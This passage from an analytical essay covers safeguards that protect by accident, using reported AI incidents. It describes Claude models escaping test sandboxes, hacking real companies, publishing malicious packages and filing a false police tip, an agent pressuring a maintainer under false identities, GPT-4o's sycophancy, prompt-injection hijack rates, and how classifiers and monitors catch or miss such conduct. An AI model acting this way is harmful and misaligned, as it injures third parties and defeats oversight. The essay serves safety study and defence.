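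Reports also leave out harm that investigators never traced to a missing control, so there could be many more lapses than published cases. *A systematic review of the epidemiology of human monkeypox outbreaks* describes a related problem, "outbreak bias", in which unusual outbreaks get extra attention but are less typical of the disease. The number of recorded failures also depends on how much people search. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures by his agents, 48 of which were outdated documents. He found 35 of those 48 on a single day, when he ran two full audits.

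To learn how often removing a control does no harm, someone has to remove controls without waiting for an accident. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures. He had an agent repeat each original task in isolated copies of his files, three times with the fix for that failure and three times without it. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and the original failure returned in only one of those four when the fix was missing.

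This suggests that many removals are harmless, but six attempts at each task is a small sample. In one task, an earlier agent wiped unsaved notes with a destructive command. The newer agent never tried that command in six runs, so the guard had nothing to block. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an agent that tried it in up to 39 percent of runs could still have produced this result. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi was also checking whether each fix was still needed for the failure that prompted it. To find incidental protection, he would have needed to look for other kinds of harm as well.

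## Safeguards on AI models that cover more than they were built for

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. It then used replay, running safeguards over the record of a past incident to see whether they would have helped. One safeguard, which Anthropic had built to stop people from misusing Claude, would also have stopped Claude's own misconduct. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, concluded that part of its training process had been keeping a model from flattering users, and that an update had weakened this effect.

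### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to find hidden information. Outside firms build some of these exercises.

Released Claude models come with cyber classifiers, which are models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. They are meant to prevent users from harming others with Claude. They would also block a hacking exercise, so Anthropic switches them off to measure what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

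The exercises from one firm, Irregular, were not contained. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. This led to four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
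- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in at least one of them it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It later broke into a third party's machine.

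Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Within a day it had found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

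The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In them it found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

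Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search works, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents more to faulty operations than to the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, it judged 79 percent of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident it had clearly recognised such evidence only three times. A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins without making the models any less reckless.

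### What the replay found

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents with several safeguards. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, lets the agent work with fewer approvals and uses a classifier to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. That classifier would have blocked two of the incidents. An offline monitor, which can't block anything because it reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged two. The table shows how much of each run the safeguards flagged.

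| Safeguard | Intended to catch | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | People misusing Claude for hacking | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier | Dangerous actions by an agent | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Sabotage and extreme recklessness by a model | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Incident flagged, no percentage given |

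Anthropic tested the versions of the cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All of them reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, probably because the instructions describe an attack. A classifier can't distinguish an evaluator who asks for an attack from a criminal who does, so up to this point the classifiers were only blocking a suspicious request, as they were built to do.

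Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions to test whether the actions alone would have triggered the classifiers. This produced the figures of over 40 percent, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still attacking the simulated target as instructed. The classifiers were therefore detecting hacking in general, not the model's departure from the exercise.

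A control against misuse can also cover a model's own misconduct because it responds to the hacking, whether the idea came from the user or the model. Evaluators can't leave it on because it would also respond to the hacking in the exercise and stop it long before anything went wrong. The auto-mode classifier is meant to stop an agent's dangerous actions, so the protection it would have given was intended. It did worse here than the cyber classifiers, but it allows far more legitimate work.

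The cyber classifiers probably cover only misconduct that looks like hacking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was working, in about 60 percent of runs of simulated programming jobs unrelated to security. Some of these attempts might set off a cyber classifier, but an agent that deletes the wrong customer's files with an ordinary command probably wouldn't.

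### How well the classifiers fit the definition

Anthropic built the cyber classifiers against people misusing Claude (hazard A). The replay is good evidence that they also reduce misconduct by Claude itself (hazard B) when that misconduct involves hacking, so the first two conditions for incidental protection are met.

It is harder to know whether anyone at Anthropic had been keeping the classifiers partly because of B. Publicly, the company had explained them as a safeguard against misuse. Since the incidents, it has also described them as an extra layer of defence against this kind of behaviour, and has set special rules for partners who test unreleased models with the classifiers weakened or switched off. By using rules to make up for the missing classifiers, Anthropic is already treating the classifiers as protection. That protection may be becoming deliberate, as it did with GitLab's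 snapshots.

The case doesn't meet the fourth condition, so it was not a lapse. The classifiers were missing because they would have spoiled the test, and nobody had solved the problem of misuse. But similar reasoning does lead to lapses. The person giving instructions in a test is a trusted evaluator, so hazard A is absent and the classifiers seem unnecessary. Hazard B remains, because a trusted evaluator doesn't make the model any more careful.

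The same reasoning could lead to a real lapse. Some of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. If Anthropic became good enough at checking who its customers are, it could reasonably decide that many more of them don't need the classifiers. The checks would deal with misuse, but without the classifiers, an honest customer's agent could still attack the wrong company. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem, since it is preparing rules for the partners who use Mythos 5, similar to those for evaluators.

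Newer models have reduced hazard B without removing it. Anthropic tested models in a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The two newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

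### Protection that can stay on during a test

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. With the classifiers off, nothing else was in place to stop a model once the configuration was wrong. The incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a real-time monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

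Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the cyber classifiers, it can stay on during a hacking exercise because it allows hacking within the agreed limits. It reliably caught the behaviour in the replay, but this was an easier test for the monitor than for the cyber classifiers because Anthropic had built the monitor in response to these incidents.

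The company also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and extended its offline monitoring to most other work that its agents do internally. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with weakened safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every test.
- Evaluators should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and fix any weakness it finds.
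- They should confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- The instructions should state which systems the model may attack. They should tell it not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor that knows these limits should watch the run and end it if the model goes beyond them.

Clear instructions alone would not be enough. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits right before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 percent. An instruction given once at the start of a run with hundreds of actions may therefore have little effect by the end, whereas a monitor can check every action.

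Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The initial agreement, signed by 9 September, was for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from the investigation. Its other recent work on Anthropic deals with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's own August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic's account is therefore still the only source for the replay results.

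#### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed this access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

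AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no monitor designed to watch the test, but its general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The security team noticed, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

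### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI's case comes from the training of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used in 2025. On 25 April that year, the company finished releasing an update that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for very personal advice.

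To turn a base model into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, and the training software scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

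The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer leads by 0.3. If user approval gets a weight of w and the primary signal keeps the rest, the lead becomes 0.3(1 − w) − 0.45w, or 0.3 − 0.75w. At a weight of 30 percent, the candid answer still leads by 0.075, but above 40 percent the flattering answer wins.

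Suppose the update contains another change, which by itself would reduce the lead from 0.3 to 0.2. When engineers test the two changes separately, the candid answer still comes out ahead both times. But if the effects add up, combining the changes puts the candid answer 0.025 behind. OpenAI suspects that something like this happened, since each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. In the example, the primary signal still gives every answer the same score as before but has less weight, so a reviewer looking for a removed safeguard would not find one.

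#### The checks before release

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the release process did not yet include this work.

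In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the company had just trained the model partly on such clicks. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well, so the test was not, in process engineers' terms, independent of the fault it needed to catch.

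Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

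#### Whether the protection was incidental

OpenAI didn't say what its primary reward signal measures or whether it designed the signal to limit sycophancy. If the signal measured how well answers followed the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, the protection was at least partly intended. If it measured something like correctness, the protection could have been a side effect of rewarding true answers over pleasant ones. OpenAI had no sycophancy test before release, which suggests that nobody was checking whether the signal still limited sycophancy. This doesn't show that the protection was unintended, because developers can also fail to check safeguards they designed.

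The ending fits the definition only in part, because OpenAI had not finished solving the problem for which it had created the primary signal, and it didn't retire the signal. The case is closer to the repair of a flaw that was also protective. Before the update, the training took too little account of what users thought of the answers, which also limited the reward for flattering them. OpenAI's attempt to correct this seems to have helped cause the harm, though that is uncertain because the company had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

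After restoring the old version, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model by hand. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers. Whatever the primary signal was designed to do, a direct test for sycophancy can reveal a loss of protection even if nobody knows which part of the training had provided it.

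## When an AI system is safe because it is not able enough

An AI agent that often fails at complicated jobs is a poor tool for attackers as well as for users. Its developers see the failures as a flaw and work to fix them. If they succeed, the protection ends. Unlike the flaws at Cloudflare and Fukushima, limited ability is a protection that some people know about, and AI developers cite it as a reason a system is safe to release.

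### Attacks that agents didn't finish

Web agents read pages that strangers can write on. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions on such a page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this succeeds on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, isolated from the live web. The agents had simple jobs, such as commenting on a post. The attacker could only write posts and comments, as any user can, and had 21 possible goals, including deleting the user's project, gaining access to it or sending a phishing message.

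The researchers recorded whether each attack turned the agent from its user's task to the planted instructions, and whether the agent then achieved the attacker's goal. Agents began to follow the instructions in 16 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the goal in only 0 to 17 percent. In the conference version of the paper, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The table shows their main results, from spring 2025, for five models. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

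| Model | Followed the planted instructions | Achieved the attacker's goal | Share of hijacked agents that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

OpenAI had trained o1 to give its user's instructions priority over text it comes across while working, but o1 was still the easiest model to hijack and the most likely to complete the attacker's task. The model may not be the only cause, because the researchers ran the models in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The numbers are also small. If there were 84 attempts per model, which would fit the percentages, the other four models achieved the attacker's goal between one and three times each.

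This protection can disappear quickly as the agent improves. Suppose an attacker's goal takes ten steps and the agent gets each step right 80 percent of the time. If errors are independent, a hijacked agent completes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the attacks. At 90 percent per step it completes about 35 percent, and at 99 percent it completes about 90 percent. Developers want this improvement because users' tasks consist of similar steps.

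Agents could also become harder to hijack, which would counteract the added risk from their greater ability. If o1 had finished 90 percent of the attacks it began, attackers would have succeeded in 77 percent of cases. To bring that back to 17 percent, OpenAI would have had to cut the hijacking rate from 86 percent to about 19 percent. Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents might be less secure unless developers add proper defences.

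### Agents in 2026

Comparable completion rates for 2026 agents are hard to find. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) used WASP but counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent was diverted. By that measure, a basic agent was still vulnerable. PRUDENTIA, an agent with added security mechanisms, blocked every attack and completed more of its users' tasks. These mechanisms don't rely on the agent's mistakes, so a more capable model shouldn't weaken them the way it weakens security by incompetence.

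A low score doesn't always show that an agent can resist an attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of WASP's original tasks, posting a comment, without reading the text that contains the planted instructions. The paper changes the task so that the agent has to read the text to decide what to post.

Hesitation can have a similar effect. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used AgentDojo, which tests agents on simulated banking, travel and office work. With the default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attacker's goal. The researchers read the records and found that it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so they told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A company might add the same instruction to make its agent less tiresome to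 use, and would then lose any protection the hesitation had given.

General measures of ability suggest that incompetence now protects users much less than it did. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours (margin of error 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A person could achieve most of WASP's attacker goals in a few minutes. This evidence is indirect, because a model that is good at long software tasks may still be clumsy on websites. But during Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database, which was much harder than adding a stranger to a project.

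### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that uses an "inability argument": the risk is acceptable because the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer names several dangerous levels of ability and provides evidence that the system has reached none of them. The paper offers this only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

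*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how a developer could support the claim that a system is not able enough to cause unacceptable harm. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists ways that the system or its users could cause such harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them couldn't cause harm in those ways either. The developer trains the system on these tasks, perhaps with human examples, and checks that it still fails. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now AISI), applies the same approach to hacking.

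The claim that a system is unable to cause harm is meant to hold even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. A system that could cause harm but refuses therefore doesn't qualify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs this distinction by listing both refusal training and true inability as "intrinsic" limits. Refusal is a safeguard that developers add on purpose and have to maintain, whereas inability lasts without maintenance until somebody improves the model.

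#### Do the tests bring out everything the system can do?

An inability argument fails if the system could have done the exercises under better conditions. Clymer and colleagues therefore require evidence that the extra training reliably brings out the relevant abilities. But a system can fail a test for other reasons, as Haiku 4.5's hesitation shows. It might also recognise the test and hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that they might notice more often that they are being tested.

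The tests can also be too easy. If a model passes most of them, they no longer show what it can't do. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, on the general trend, and on some information from Anthropic. That judgement may well have been right, but it is weaker evidence of inability than a set of tasks the model plainly can't do. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

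#### Does the result last as long as the deployment?

The system must also remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it. A developer can't test this directly, because users will find new instructions and engineers will build better tools and harnesses after the tests end. These changes may make little difference to any one model, but a conclusion about AI agents in general can go out of date very quickly. METR (2026) concluded in June that agents could not yet keep a large operation going outside their developers' control, and expected this to change within months.

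#### Will anyone replace the argument in time?

Somebody has to notice that the argument is about to fail and have other protection ready. Companies try to do this by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Thresholds can work. For example, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because internal tests showed great progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

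However, the company that has to act on a threshold usually also sets it, runs the tests and loses money by stopping. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, including the one for automating AI research. A company can have good reasons for such a change, since it learns more about a danger as its models approach it. But a company under pressure to release a model would also change its thresholds at that point, so outsiders need to see the reasons.

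### From Claude Opus 4 to the models of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to strengthen its protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below it. Until May 2025, all its models ran under basic protections. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 needed nothing more, but expected that a later model might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore prepared stronger protections in advance.

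Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections meant to keep people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. Anthropic said they included classifiers that block dangerous information and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

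Anthropic handled the end of this inability argument well. It acted when it could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The replacement safeguards were ready because engineers had started on them while the old argument still held. But deliberate safeguards can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says the company disclosed that its classifiers had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months before anyone noticed.

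The new protections also had side effects. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers "may incidentally prevent" people from obtaining some commonly available facts. More usefully, limiting outgoing data required the company to learn how data moves through its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold for weapons. That finding would be a good reason to relax the classifiers, but the company would still benefit from understanding its own systems better.

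#### METR's reviews

For other dangers, limited ability remained an important part of the safety argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

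In March 2026, METR (2026) also agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record was useful evidence only about a model running under Anthropic's monitoring and security measures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because later evidence showed that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

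By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those with harmful aims or habits of their own) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing.

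The first claim in Anthropic's report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims deal with their alignment and with measures that would limit the harm. On METR's reading, however, the risk estimate rested mostly on the evidence about capabilities. If Anthropic's next model is much more capable, that evidence will no longer apply, and the company will need better evidence about alignment and monitoring just to keep the estimate at "low", even if nothing else about the model has become worse.

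In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little early warning if outside reviewers can't tell almost four months later whether a model had crossed it.

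### Is a measured limit still incidental?

A developer could reply that this is not protection by coincidence, because the company has measured the limit, declared that its safety case depends on it, and said when that argument will stop holding. GitLab's snapshots stopped being incidental in much the same way.

The reply is right that the worst part of a lapse is that nobody sees it coming. Anthropic expected to lose the inability argument for weapons and had a replacement ready. But GitLab decided to keep taking snapshots, whereas a developer that declares a limit usually keeps trying to remove it. The owner of the loading bay could likewise write down that the noise rule keeps people out from under the crane and still order the quiet compressor. The note would be useful only if it led someone to fence off the bay before the compressor arrived.

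Limited ability becomes a control in the full sense when a developer is willing to keep a system limited for the sake of safety. OpenAI did this, at least for a time, when it paused in August. Anthropic's position is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objects that the current scaling policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, once Anthropic can no longer argue that a system is safe because of its limited ability, it must find a new argument but doesn't necessarily have to wait until it has one.

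Declaring the limit is also difficult. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and arguably a safety concern, but the redactions mean that outsiders can learn that a limit exists without being able to check how close the models are to it.

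Even a perfect safety case covers only the harms it lists. A weak model is also bad at causing harms that nobody has listed, but that protection is still incidental. The attackers in WASP wanted to get into a project or delete a post, which is far less serious than the catastrophes Anthropic's thresholds are meant for. A company that uses a web agent may never have measured how often the agent would fail at an attacker's task like these. It could lose the protection in a routine upgrade to a model it chose for making fewer mistakes.

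## Finding incidental protection around AI agents

A company about to upgrade its web agent can't look up what harm the old model's clumsiness was preventing, because nobody wrote it down. The harness, the credentials and the approval steps may also be preventing harm that nobody has documented, since people set them up mostly to save money, avoid confusion or keep the agent's work tidy.

### Where to look

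The table lists five likely places. Whether any of them protects someone depends on the deployment.

| Part of the deployment | Usual reason for it | What else it may hold back | What makes it look unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Catching mistakes and untidy work | Deletions, leaks and actions nobody asked for | The agent's work is good enough to accept unread |
| Spending and step limits | Controlling the bill and stopping endless loops | Long attacks, purchases and paid sign-ups | Models get cheaper and stop going in circles |
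| Short memory | The cost and difficulty of keeping more | Planted instructions that would otherwise last | The agent gets a better memory |
| Read-only test credentials | Keeping trials from changing real data | Damage by a hijacked or reckless agent | The trial succeeds |
| Harness instructions for weaker models | Making up for a model's bad habits | Hasty actions that nobody can undo | A new model lacks the habit |

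Lack of money delayed Mythos 5 but didn't stop it during Anthropic's hacking tests. The model needed an email address to publish its malicious package, and a phone number to register the address. Anthropic found that the model tried to pay for a number using login details for online payment processors, and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free provider of disposable addresses that the code library hadn't blocked. An agent with a company card might have bought the number at once. An eight-hour time limit, set purely to control costs, would also have cut short every run in which a Claude model broke into real systems, though perhaps not before the first harm.

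An agent that starts every session with an empty memory forgets any instructions an attacker planted on a page it read yesterday. Users find the forgetfulness tiresome, so developers let the agent keep notes. The agent may then copy the planted instructions into its notes and follow them in a later session.

Teams usually remove an agent's read-only credentials when it moves from a trial to real work. They may also raise the spending limit and drop some approvals on the same day because the trial went well, even though all three restrictions were in place during the trial.

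Harness instructions are the easiest incidental protections to overlook because they look like advice rather than safeguards. Suppose a developer told a weak model to save a copy of the project after every step because it often lost track of what it was doing. The copies also let people undo a destructive command. A stronger model doesn't lose track, so the developer deletes the instruction to save time, which removes that protection too.

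Developers do revise their harnesses like this. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described how engineers tune Claude Code for each new model before release. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Among other measures, the engineers told it to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released this instruction with the model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, but withdrew it four days later, after broader tests showed that it hurt the model's coding. The tests measured coding quality, not safety. But a person watching the agent can also read the text between actions to see its planned next step, so limiting that text could make the agent harder to supervise.

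Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and has added a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less intelligent. It has also told its developers to limit instructions written for one model to that model. This prevents an instruction that corrects one model's habits from hampering another, but the instruction also stops applying by default when a customer switches models. Page-table isolation similarly ends when an owner buys a newer processor.

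Claude Code's auto mode removes many approval prompts, but a person reading those prompts may also notice that the agent has misunderstood the job. To learn what protection is lost without them, a developer would have to look at what people had been rejecting, and why.

### Incident reports that record luck

Engineers often discover incidental protection when a failure does less damage than it could have. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a sample incident report, has a section for this called "Where we got lucky".

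In the invented incident, someone discovers a lost Shakespeare sonnet, and huge numbers of people search for a word in it that appears in none of his known works. The software fails to release a small resource whenever a search finds nothing. Such searches are normally too rare for anyone to notice the fault, but now they bring the search service down for 66 minutes. The engineers record three pieces of luck. A mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the sonnet, the server logs contained details that pointed to the fault, and adding the sonnet to the search index stopped the crashes because the word now had a match.

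These three are not equally likely to help next time. Somebody happened to write to the mailing list during the outage, and the message happened to be at the top of an engineer's inbox. The detailed logs would probably help again, unless someone shortened them to save storage, but none of the report's nine follow-up tasks involves keeping them. Adding the sonnet only masked the fault, which would have come back with the next unknown word if the engineers hadn't also repaired it.

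A team that wants to find incidental protection could therefore also record in each entry whether the protection would help again and who could remove it without knowing that it had helped. For example, suppose an agent failed to wipe a folder because its login had expired. Whether this would help again depends on how often logins expire, and the protection could be removed by whoever is working on a complaint that they expire too often.

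This method depends on someone deciding that an incident took place, and people may not do so when chance prevented the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw ruined it, and in a third the flaw appeared but chance saved it. People judged the manager in the third version about as favourably as the one whose mission succeeded, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley also found that knowing about earlier near misses made people more willing to take the same risk, because it seemed smaller to them.

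When an agent tries to delete a database and is denied permission, the engineer will probably feel that the system worked and record nothing. A company can avoid relying on anyone's judgement by, for example, requiring a short entry whenever a permission blocks a deletion or a limit ends a run.

### What stopped it, and was that its job?

People learn more from a near miss when they ask what stopped it and whether it was meant to. A false tip that Claude sent to the police in Philadelphia is a good case for practising these questions.

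In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model came to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases. It filled in the tip form for a real killing, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

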